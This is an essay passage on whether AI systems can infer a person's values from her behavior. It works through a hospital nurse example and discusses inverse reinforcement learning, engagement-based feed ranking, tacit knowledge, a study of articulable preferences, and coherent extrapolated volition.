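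### Values and how a person pursues them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where we assume nothing about how people err. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a **planner** *p*, which turns those scores into behavior. The planner includes her good sense as well as her biases and lapses. They suppose that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behavior if together they produce it.

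Their first result is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behavior. The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behavior regardless of the reward. A system that acts on the wrong reward function may do great harm. Whatever it does, its shortfall would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that it can't rule out.

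Taken alone, this result is not very worrying. Any set of data fits endless explanations, and scientists manage by preferring simple ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. For the nurse, these would be:

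1. Her reward is zero whatever happens, and her planner ignores rewards and produces exactly what she does. She wants nothing.
2. Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward. She wants everything she does, including clearing her throat.
3. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and never fails to do it.

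The absurd explanations of a person's behavior are short because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce it. Any compatible explanation must contain that information, so none can be much shorter. A sensible explanation, such as that she cares about honesty but gets impatient before lunch, must also specify which actions are lapses and how bad they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this makes sensible explanations longer than the absurd ones. In support, they point to how much people disagree about lapses. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same conduct, and people faced with certain gambles disagree about which choice is rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

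Another explanation seems more dangerous. It starts from the sensible account of the nurse and reverses both her values and the way she pursues them. In this version, she wants patients to be deceived and miserable, but she plans so perversely that she usually comforts them and tells them the truth. The program for this account is almost no longer than the program for the sensible one. A system that accepted it would predict everything she does, but if asked to help her get what she wants, it would start lying to patients.

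These results don't hold for every programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express simple operations briefly, such as putting a minus sign in front of a number. This restriction seems fair, since anyone who designed a language around the right answer would already need to know that answer.

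Talking is also behavior, so an interview has the same problem. If the nurse says that she hates lying, the reversed account predicts that too. Her statements and traces together therefore don't determine her values unless the observer assumes something about how sincere statements relate to values.

The hospital can copy the nurse without knowing which explanation of her conduct is right, because every compatible explanation predicts the same conduct. But if it wants to serve her values better than she does on a bad afternoon, it must decide which parts of her conduct are lapses.

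### Assumptions that help

Later work has clarified which assumptions make it possible to infer values from behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two difficulties. The first is that several reward functions may fit a person's behavior even if we know exactly how she turns values into actions, since people can do the same thing for different reasons. The second is that we never know this exactly, because a complete account would answer many of the main open questions in psychology.

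More varied observations help with the first difficulty. Suppose the nurse phones a patient's family because a call usually brings somebody to the bedside. One model rewards only good conversations. A second adds a bonus for phoning and subtracts a matching amount when a relative arrives. Both predict the same choices at her current hospital, as Rawat and Rust's general formula implies. But if she moves to a hospital where most families live abroad and her calls bring nobody, the second model never subtracts the bonus, so it predicts far more calls than the first. Watching her in both hospitals could show which model is right.

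Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if people choose according to the noisy model, an observer can recover their rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in sufficiently different environments. The observer can also compare people who have the same rewards but care about the future to different degrees. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a condition that researchers can check to find out whether a set of experts is varied enough. In the hospital example, this might mean observing the nurse in a hospice and an emergency department, or comparing her with a colleague who cares more about the future. But the observer would already have to know that the nurse's values don't change between the two settings, or that her colleague shares them.

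The second difficulty is harder to remove. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which the wrong model of behavior led to large errors about rewards, though better models reduced the errors. Researchers have therefore built known human tendencies into their models, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, called **resource rationality**, that people's apparent mistakes result from using limited time, memory and attention reasonably well. A habit, for instance, may save the effort of planning. They think this assumption might exclude the absurd explanations. It seems to count against the perverse planner, since it is hard to see what effort anyone would save by always doing the opposite of what she wants.

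However, they also want systems to give more weight to decisions people deliberate over for longer. That would suit someone choosing a pension, but it could make a system discount the nurse's best judgments, which take her a second or two. The system would do better to consider how much practice she has had with that kind of patient, as well as how long she took.

Inference from choices can work very well when its assumptions roughly fit. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Its designers knew in advance that travelers care about things like distance, traffic, hills and scenery, and could record them, but nobody has a comparable list of what people care about when bad news is delivered.

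### When neither option is better

If the nurse told half her patients everything at once and waited with the other half, the simple model would set Δ to zero and treat the two options as equally good to her. Wang argues that choices rarely justify this conclusion. Two options may be **incommensurable**, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the options had been equal, a slightly more useful post in the army should have decided the matter, so they weren't equal if that improvement would have left him as torn as before.

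Suppose a traveler chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. She may prefer Lisbon, or she may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily. She may also have started without a preference and formed one by thinking about it. The booking is the same in each case. In the last case, it records a preference, but it would be misleading to say that the system had discovered what she wanted all along.

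The small improvement test is hard to apply to records. Suppose β is 1 and the nurse is indifferent between telling and waiting. Improving one option by 0.1 would raise the chance that she chooses it from 50 to about 52.5 percent. The hospital would need well over a thousand comparable patients to detect that difference. Even then, a nurse who didn't respond to the improvement might only be uncertain which option was better.

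Asking her seems more promising than Wang thinks. Wang doubts that surveys could separate incommensurability from uncertainty, since most people have never had to draw the distinction. But an interviewer could avoid the word "incommensurability" and ask whether an extra free half hour today would settle the question, then what more she would need to find out. If it wouldn't, and she has nothing more to find out, she is probably neither indifferent nor short of information. Her answers would be useful to the hospital, though they wouldn't persuade the minority of philosophers who think hard choices always come from ignorance.

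Wang also suggests that a system could recognize hard choices by using several scoring rules with slightly different weights. When the nurse's principles were weighted 3 for honesty and 2 for company, waiting until evening won by 4 to 3. If company had a weight of 1.4 instead, telling would win by 3 to 2.8. Because the two rules give different answers, a system that used both could leave the decision to the nurse. This is better than pretending the weights are precise, but the designers can't determine from her past choices how wide a range of weights to allow.

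### What a preference leaves out

Even a correct list of the nurse's preferences could omit what she understands by kindness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks options. Honesty, helpfulness and health are "thick" concepts, which describe something as well as evaluate it, and kindness seems to be one too. To judge whether an action helped someone, we have to work out what that person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. The figure of 2.20 doesn't include this information. If the hospital started offering bad news by video call, we couldn't infer from the figure what the nurse would think of it, but if we knew that she waits out of kindness, we could at least ask whether the call would be kind.

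Promises cause a similar problem, because the usual reward function scores each moment separately. If the nurse promises a woman at noon that they will talk when her daughter arrives, whether the nurse should start that conversation at six depends on the promise. Designers can include the promise in their description of the situation at six, but first they have to realize that it matters.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then acts. This describes the nurse more believably than a single hidden score does, though they concede that decisions alone may not reveal what her standards mean to her. A defender of choice data could reply that a system able to predict her choices in every new situation would need something that functions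 as a concept of kindness. That seems right, but the hospital has only a few hundred charts about a narrow range of situations, and a cruder rule might predict those just as well.

### Clicks and stated wants

Social media companies infer from people's behavior what they want, on an enormous scale. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well this ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether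 they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their feed. So the political tweets that held people's attention differed from the ones they said they wanted.

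The differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The users' answers are also an imperfect measure of their values. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by those answers, the feed contained less anger and less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much hostility toward the other side. Some readers may value posts that are hostile to the other side, while others might be embarrassed to learn that they had asked for them.

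A later study suggests that some traces are much better evidence of values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm tended to promote among those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' stated values. In a repeat of the study, this correlation was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

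Reposts fit people's stated values fairly well, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, but replies barely correlated with them (−0.07 and 0.06). People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that treats replies as approval could learn to show people more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 recorded engagements from 149 people, and they say this explanation still needs a causal test. But it shows why the hospital shouldn't assume that the nurse cares most about the patients she spends the most time with, since she may be spending that time arguing with their families.

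Observing people for longer may correct some of these mistakes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose impulses conflict with what they really want. In the model, changes to a platform can steadily increase the time people spend there until they abruptly quit. Quitting is also behavioral data, and it shows a problem that wasn't apparent from the rising hours, but only after the users have left.

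### How people manage it

The strongest reply to all these results is that people read one another's values from conduct every day. The student has never wondered whether the nurse wants her patients to suffer but keeps failing to harm them. After a week on the ward, he could say that she hates lying, and he would be right. He couldn't know this if behavior left values as undetermined as the theorem suggests.

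Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. They answer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The student assumes that a wince means discomfort, that tired people cut corners and that hardly anyone acts to defeat their own goals. Because he is largely right, he can learn a lot from what she does. Designers could give a learning system the same assumptions, or it might learn them from what people write about one another. Traces alone therefore don't determine values, but this is a much smaller problem for an observer who already understands people.

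Shared psychology is still not enough for the finer details, which may be why partners chose better gifts than most relatives in Waldfogel's study. An aunt understands people as well as a husband does, but he has usually seen more of what his wife does with her presents. Similarly, the student could work out why the nurse waited with ten of her patients only if he had been in the room and noticed where they were looking.

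Shared assumptions can also mislead an observer about unusual people. If everyone on a ward believes that patients want to hear bad news alone, they may think a new nurse is timid because she waits for the family. Where she trained, it would have been cruel not to wait. Her colleagues could correct their mistake by asking her why she waits.

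## What systems learn from examples that no one put into words

The student spent a week on the ward and learned from it that the nurse hates lying, though no one gave him a rule. If a machine can learn in the same way, it may not matter much to the hospital that she can't say what guides her. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument. Someone who raises it accepts that part of what she values is unspoken, and denies only that a learning system must therefore miss it.

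### Driving and surgery

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a leading critic of early AI, claimed that computers could never drive cars, as Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine*. He thought that computers need explicit instructions and that nobody could write out a driver's skill that way. Collins also predicted that no computer would drive through traffic to a destination, but his reason was that this takes social knowledge. For example, a driver has to judge whether a man at the kerb is about to cross or is waiting for a friend.

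Waymo has sold rides in driverless cars in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020, and has since expanded to other American cities. Its cars rely heavily on neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, a network takes in an example, such as a camera image, and produces an answer. An algorithm compares this answer with the correct one and works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can recognize cyclists, even though nobody has programmed in a description of one.

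Lowney says that Dreyfus and Collins were "not really" wrong. Nobody has turned driving into readable rules, and programmers can't easily tell what the units between input and answer contribute. Collins would count a working machine as a way of making the skill explicit, but Lowney replies that taking a network apart doesn't give us an account of the skill, just as examining Polanyi's clues closely doesn't restore the whole they formed. He seems right about this, but he judges the predictions too generously, because Dreyfus also thought a computer would need the instructions that he correctly said nobody could write.

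Driverless cars are imperfect evidence for learning from examples, because their designers also give them detailed maps and traffic rules, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Surgery provides a cleaner case. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* on a robot that had learned one stage of gallbladder removal by imitating recorded demonstrations. Without human help, it successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. The researchers had also labeled the demonstrations with short verbal instructions, so the robot didn't learn from movement alone, but the surgeons didn't have to explain how hard to pull. The organs were outside the body, which made the job easier because they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

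Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that such systems move the tacit part of a skill without removing it. Their example is a line of programs that search for mathematical proofs, in which a network suggests steps and a separate program rigorously checks the finished proof. The check shows that the proof is correct, but nobody can say why the network favored one step over another. If a hospital trained a system on the nurse's judgments, it might similarly find that nobody could explain the system's judgments or the nurse's.

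### When people can simply say it

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the success of learning from examples has made AI researchers overconfident. In "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, he points out that AI developed abilities in roughly the opposite order to a baby. Computers played chess and applied experts' rules long before they could recognize a face or a voice, because people could state the rules of chess but not how they recognize faces. Computers learned to recognize faces and voices when labeled images and recordings became plentiful.

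Kambhampati complains that researchers then began to learn from data even what people could have told them. One team used billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. He has also heard of companies that convert their written procedures into data so that a system can relearn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's instructions and insists on working them out by watching.

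Learning from examples alone can also be dangerous. Kambhampati cites a commercially approved skin cancer detection system that was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles. A doctor could have told the designers in one sentence that ink doesn't matter. The nurse can likewise say "we don't deceive patients here", but a system that had to infer this from recordings might conclude instead that she avoids the word "fine".

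### Measuring what criteria miss

The hospital would therefore like to know how much of a judgment it can get from stated criteria and how much only from examples. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated this for seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. They collected 2.8 million texts, along with 317 million judgments that people had already made about them, and set up 42 prediction tasks. The judgments included editors' decisions to cover press releases, juries' choices of prizewinners, and Reddit users' votes for jokes.

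They treat each judgment as the sum of four parts:

judgment = what a program can check + what words can state + shared preference that neither captures + noise and personal preference.

To separate the parts, they built three models for each task. The first uses only program checks, such as a count of how many failed software tests a proposed change would fix. The second adds written criteria, such as whether a story reads smoothly aloud. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and the researchers fit the weights that best predict people's judgments. The third, called the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgments. It can also use the scores, but nobody has to specify what else it should use.

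The **articulability gap** is the difference between how well the full model predicts people's judgments and how well the programs and written criteria do. The gap would look too large if the list of criteria were short or careless, or if the full model had picked up irrelevant clues, like the ink beside the moles. Much of the study is an attempt to rule out these two errors.

Spangher and colleagues ran several automated searches for criteria. In one, a language model compared texts that people had liked and disliked, and proposed differences between them. It then reviewed the cases its criteria had got wrong and tried again. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

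They estimated the value of the criteria they hadn't found with a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If a biologist's latest trip still turns up many new species, plenty probably remain. Let *G* be the improvement in prediction from the criteria the search found, and *μ* the share of proposals in the last round that were new. If searches tend to find the most useful criteria first, the missing ones can add at most about

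*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*).

For example, if the search improved a model's score by 0.02 and 60 percent of the last proposals were new, the missing criteria could add about 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.03. This estimate would be too low if every round had missed one rare but very valuable criterion. For stories that crowds rated, that criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as everything the search found in its best round to close the gap. In four other tasks, including the choice of a news site's most-read articles, missing criteria could close the whole gap, so Spangher and colleagues don't treat those gaps as evidence of unstated preference.

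To find irrelevant clues, they checked whether a feature still predicted people's judgments after they scrambled the words of each text, and whether it stopped doing so when they compared only texts from the same period or genre. They then had a language model assess whether the feature was related to quality. They deleted some clues from the texts and statistically removed the influence of others. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the popular jokes and 15 percent of the others, and the checks detected it.

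### Stories that crowds like

The models' scores have a simple meaning. Take one text that people favored and one that they didn't, both at random. The score is the chance that the model ranks the favored one higher, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On stories that Reddit users had voted for, the programs and written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. After subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would achieve, the share of the preference that criteria captured is

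(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 0.57.

About 57 percent of what the full model could recover was therefore articulable, and 43 percent was not.

The true articulable share is probably higher. When Spangher and colleagues subtracted the influence of 70 irrelevant clues, the full model's score fell to 0.737, which would raise the share to about 70 percent (0.165 / 0.237). This may subtract too much, because a longer story can also be a better one. But votes also depend on when a story appears, and timing information alone predicted them better (0.829) than the full model did. Among stories posted at a similar point, the gap was about 30 percent smaller, though it didn't disappear.

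The correction for irrelevant clues also weakens the claim that every field has a gap. Spangher and colleagues applied it to 13 tasks, and in ten of them the full model then did no better than the written criteria. They consider those ten results uninformative because the correction also removes genuine quality. That is reasonable, but the evidence for unstated preference is still much stronger for stories and academic citations, where a gap remained, than for software or press releases.

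### Jokes, papers and kinds of judge

The table gives the average share that written criteria missed in each field. These averages cover 19 of the tasks and were calculated before the correction for irrelevant clues.

| Field | Share of recoverable preference that criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 39% |
| Fiction | 39% |
| Humor | 15% |
| Software | 14% |
| Comments on proposed regulations | 14% |
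| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

Written criteria captured about 85 percent of the recoverable preference for jokes on Reddit, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the most useful criteria were whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal and how likely people are to share it. Programs captured only about 30 percent of preference in humor overall.

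These criteria are less explicit than they look. If someone tells you that a good joke misdirects its audience, you still have to recognize whether a particular joke does. The language model that scored the jokes was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and presumably relied on it. When Spangher and colleagues had a much smaller model apply the same criteria, the score fell from 0.752 to 0.679, though the larger model may have had an advantage because it had helped find the criteria. Ryle's stupid chess player had similar trouble applying maxims. So "articulable" in this study means that words are enough for a very well-read reader, and the nurse's four principles might be more useful to such a reader than to a new employee.

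Written criteria did best where experts had picked a few winners and worst where crowds had voted. For academic papers, they captured 64 percent of the recoverable preference behind prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. They also tended to miss more when more people took part in a judgment (rank correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues see this as support for Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But expert judges often have to defend their choices and may prefer work whose merits they can explain, while Reddit users don't have to justify their votes. Since crowds are both larger and less accountable than juries, we can't tell from these data which difference matters.

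Some of what looked like unspoken preference was disagreement between groups. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums for longer writing. One set of weights for all four forums scored 0.606. With the same criteria but separate weights for the forum about books, the score for that forum was 0.837. Its moderators had standards that were fairly easy to put into words but differed from those of other moderators. A hospital that pooled records from two wards with different customs could similarly conclude, wrongly, that its nurses' judgment can't be put into words. Disagreement can't explain every gap, though, because giving subfields separate weights didn't help in eight other tasks.

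For citations, the criteria left out information about other papers, among other things. Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria model a crude memory of how similar papers had done, without adding any criteria, and this closed 46 percent of the gap. A reader can't tell from one paper whether its idea is new, just as a colleague who had known only one frightened patient couldn't tell how unusual the nurse's next one was.

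### Choosing by the list

A gap in prediction matters more when a system uses its predictions to choose. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts from which people had chosen, such as several answers to one question, and had each model pick one text from each group. They define selection regret as the full model's success rate minus the criteria model's. The table shows five of the 16 tasks.

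| Task | Extra successes per 100 choices with the full model | Odds that people chose the full model's pick when the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 17.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Acceptance of papers | 10.9 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 6.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers a conference singled out | 6.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Votes for stories | 6.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks. The size of the articulability gap doesn't reliably predict which tasks have the most regret, because a small error matters more when the candidates are close. The hospital would have the same difficulty, since a list that predicts the nurse well on average could still fail her when two ways of breaking the news are almost equally good.

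Spangher and colleagues also compared how the two models choose among AI-written texts. For each writing prompt, they generated 18 responses and added stories by people. On average, the full model's top choice ranked at about the 70th percentile under the criteria model, but the criteria model's top choice ranked only at about the 60th percentile under the full model. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model picked a scene between a master and an apprentice, full of dialogue and rising tension. The full model picked a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model tended to give higher scores to escalation and payoff, and the full model to rhythm, subtext and voice.

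The likely explanation is that a story people would love usually meets most of the written criteria, but the story that best meets them may lack qualities the criteria omit. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. But nobody rated the generated stories, so the ones the full model ranked highest may not have been better. The researchers also didn't train a system to write stories that either model would rank highly, which would be a more direct test. If they are right, a hospital that used its list to pick the most honest and considerate of 18 draft messages could choose one that the nurse would never send.

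### A group's taste and one person's

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations for the gaps, but no specialist wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might have thought of something the searches missed. The comparison of flight instructors with statistical models is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because interviews often produced the better description.

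The full model could also have missed things because it had only text. For academic papers, that text was mostly an abstract and some basic details. The model scored 0.777 at predicting acceptance, while the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers scored 0.881. A transcript of the nurse's conversations would also leave out her voice and the patient's face.

The study's treatment of individuals is a bigger problem for the hospital. Most of the judgments reflect what groups reward, and the four-part sum lumps personal preference together with noise. On a mathematics forum where users reward good answers, the gap was about as large for users new to the full model (0.032) as for users whose choices were in its training data (0.029). The full model had therefore learned a taste that users share, as the researchers wanted to show, and apparently little about particular people. But where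 the nurse's idea of kindness differs from the ward's, the same method would count the difference as noise.

The hospital could train a system on the nurse alone, but it would probably have too little data. In two tasks about rewards for answers, Spangher and colleagues retrained the full model on an eighth of the training data, which was still a couple of thousand answers. After allowing for irrelevant clues, they could no longer detect any advantage over the written criteria. The advantage was small even with all the data, so these tasks may understate what examples can add. Still, a few hundred charts might teach a system little about the nurse that a decent list wouldn't. It would make more sense to start with a system trained on many nurses and adjust it to her.

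Such a system might then help her explain herself. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer unstated knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices. To check the system's description of the nurse, the hospital could mix it with descriptions of other nurses and see whether she picks out her own, as the general practitioners did with their bar charts.

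### Do the models know anything?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge in this sense falls between a rule that a programmer could read in a machine's code and behavior that merely happens to fit a rule. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to any question about where the Eiffel Tower is. Davies would attribute tacit knowledge to it only if one internal mechanism produced all the answers, and not if the model had memorized an answer to each question. He also required that the mechanism's inputs and outputs have meaning, and that questions about the same fact share some feature that triggers the mechanism.

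Davies thought neural networks didn't meet the requirement of a shared feature, because a network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models represent words with related meanings by similar patterns. She cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence of common mechanisms. They edited part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then also generated text in which someone walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. If it had only memorized separate answers, altering one should have left the others unchanged.

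This is good evidence that models do more than memorize, but Davies's sense of "tacit" is different from Polanyi's. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so a model's knowledge of its location is tacit only in that nobody can read it directly off the network. Budding leaves open whether a model has knowledge in any stronger sense, and her argument doesn't show that a model could acquire the sort of judgment the nurse can't describe.

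Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, doubt that language models could learn expert judgment, at least from written sources. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them said the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they recognized it as fringe science and chose not to follow it up. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, for instance, and the style was somehow wrong. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to one another in small groups. Language models have no access to those conversations, and physicists have already made the hard judgments by the time the results are published.

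Collins and Thorne also devised a test based on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining box, which has a two-thirds chance of containing the car. Collins and Thorne set their version after an apocalypse. In April 2025, they gave it to 20 language models, and all 20 advised the contestant to switch. They also collected answers from people and analyzed ten, all of which mentioned that a survivor might prefer the goat.

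The contrast is striking but less clear than it sounds. Collins and Thorne received 14 answers from people and discarded four, including a bare "yes" that may have come from someone who reasoned just as the models did. The models are also well over a year old. Collins and Thorne expected later models to handle the puzzle because people had discussed it or developers had inserted the answer. A later model's success would therefore not count against their theory, so the puzzle is a poor test of it.

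Collins and Thorne also make a broader claim, that language models fail on any new kind of question that nobody has written about. This is now hard to maintain. Chuma and colleagues note that someone working with an AI model found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The counterexample was announced in July 2026, and a short calculation confirms it. Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics has fixed standards of success, and they allow that machines may contribute to such fields. Their argument is more plausible for judgments that depend on a group's changing views, such as the nurse's judgments about kindness.

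Even there, the obstacle may only be access. If collective knowledge lies largely in a group's language, as Collins believes, a learner could pick it up by listening and gain what *Expertise revisited I* (2016) calls "interactional expertise". Collins and Thorne accept that speech could give models more of this knowledge, but they think that what a learner hears, and in what order, also matters. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and says he still lacks what they gained from a general training in physics. Nurses who knew that the hospital was recording them might also stop saying what they think, and no training would solve that problem.

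### Predicting, noticing and caring

Budding mentions an image classifier that seemed to recognize horses very well but was responding to a watermark on every horse picture in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its scores didn't reveal the problem. A system could likewise predict the nurse's decisions without being sensitive to fear. If the patients she waits with are usually in side rooms, it might learn to wait in side rooms.

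To find out, the hospital could change one thing at a time. It could show the system recordings of an actor playing the same patient, calm or frightened, in a side room or on the open ward. If the system's advice changed with the patient's fear but not with the room, it would at least be responding to what the nurse responds to. An experiment like the one with the Eiffel Tower would go further by altering one part of the system. If that changed its advice about every frightened patient, however the fear showed, it would suggest the system had learned something general about fear and not a list of separate signs. Spangher and colleagues' scores can't establish this by themselves, because two models can predict equally well for different reasons.

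A system that shared the nurse's sensitivity could warn her that a patient she had known for an hour was more frightened than he looked. But that sensitivity wouldn't mean the system cared about him, just as skill at reading faces doesn't make a person kind. An insurance company could train a system on the same recordings and use the same sensitivity to predict when a frightened man was most likely to buy a funeral plan.

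## Whether modeling a person's reflection preserves unstated values

A system that predicted the nurse perfectly would copy the mistakes she makes on bad afternoons along with her good decisions. Some AI researchers therefore want systems to act on idealized preferences, the ones people would have after better reflection. This could keep the nurse's good judgment and remove her mistakes, if her unspoken values survive the reflection.

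### Extrapolating what people want

The best-known proposal for modeling a person's reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls **volition**. To work out someone's volition, a system would start from a readout of their brain or an approximate model of their mind, then estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further together with other people.

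A person's wish to be better can override what they have decided to do. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once his hatred faded, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

**Coherent extrapolated volition** applies this to everyone. The system would act on wishes that many people's volitions strongly shared, and it would leave options open where their future wishes were hard to predict. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general strategy **indirect normativity**. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, explains that designers who follow it specify a way to find out what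 we value, rather than the values themselves. This leaves most of the hard intellectual work to the AI.

Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI with only ten commandments would ignore nearly everything people care about. He also thinks the commandments make sense only to someone who is already human. Oakeshott would have been sympathetic to this argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses stories about genies to make a similar point. Most of our values are implicit, so a wish can be granted exactly as stated and still ruin the person who made it.

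### What reflection has to work with

Even so, extrapolation might lose what the nurse knows only in practice. The objection goes like this:

1. Reflection works on what a person can put before her mind.
2. Some of her values operate only in practice, and she can't put them before her mind without changing them.
3. So reflection leaves those values out or works on a distorted version of them.
4. A system that acts on the results may therefore act against those values.

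Polanyi's work supports the second premise. *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* (Festré and Østbye, 2024) discusses his example of a stereoscope, a viewer that shows each eye a slightly different photograph so that the two combine into one scene with depth. If you take the photographs out and look at both with both eyes, the depth disappears. Polanyi says that going back to the clues in this way, here the photographs, effaces our steps rather than retracing them. Similarly, the students who analyzed their reasons before choosing a poster seem to have lost touch with how they usually judged pictures.

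But the depth returns when you put the photographs back in the viewer, and the students also seem to have recovered within weeks. So the damage from reflection may be temporary if the person can go back to her practice before anyone acts on her conclusions.

Yudkowsky can also question the first premise. In his account, extrapolation relies on a person's "yuck" reaction to an imagined outcome, which they can have without stating a principle. Whether the extrapolation preserves that reaction depends on what the system extrapolates from.

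### Three versions of the nurse

Suppose the hospital has only a model fitted to the nurse's four written principles and her charts, and uses it to estimate what she would want after a year's thought. The charts don't show that the ten patients she kept waiting were looking at the door. Because thoughtful people dislike inconsistency, the model might predict that she would regard the ten delays as lapses and resolve to tell everyone. A system that only predicted her behavior would have treated the delays as noise, but the model of her reflection treats them as faults she supposedly wants to correct. The hospital can then claim to be carrying out her considered wishes.

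The objection clearly applies to modeling a person's reflection, but the problem starts earlier, when the data is collected. Reflection can't restore a cue that nobody recorded, though video might have captured it.

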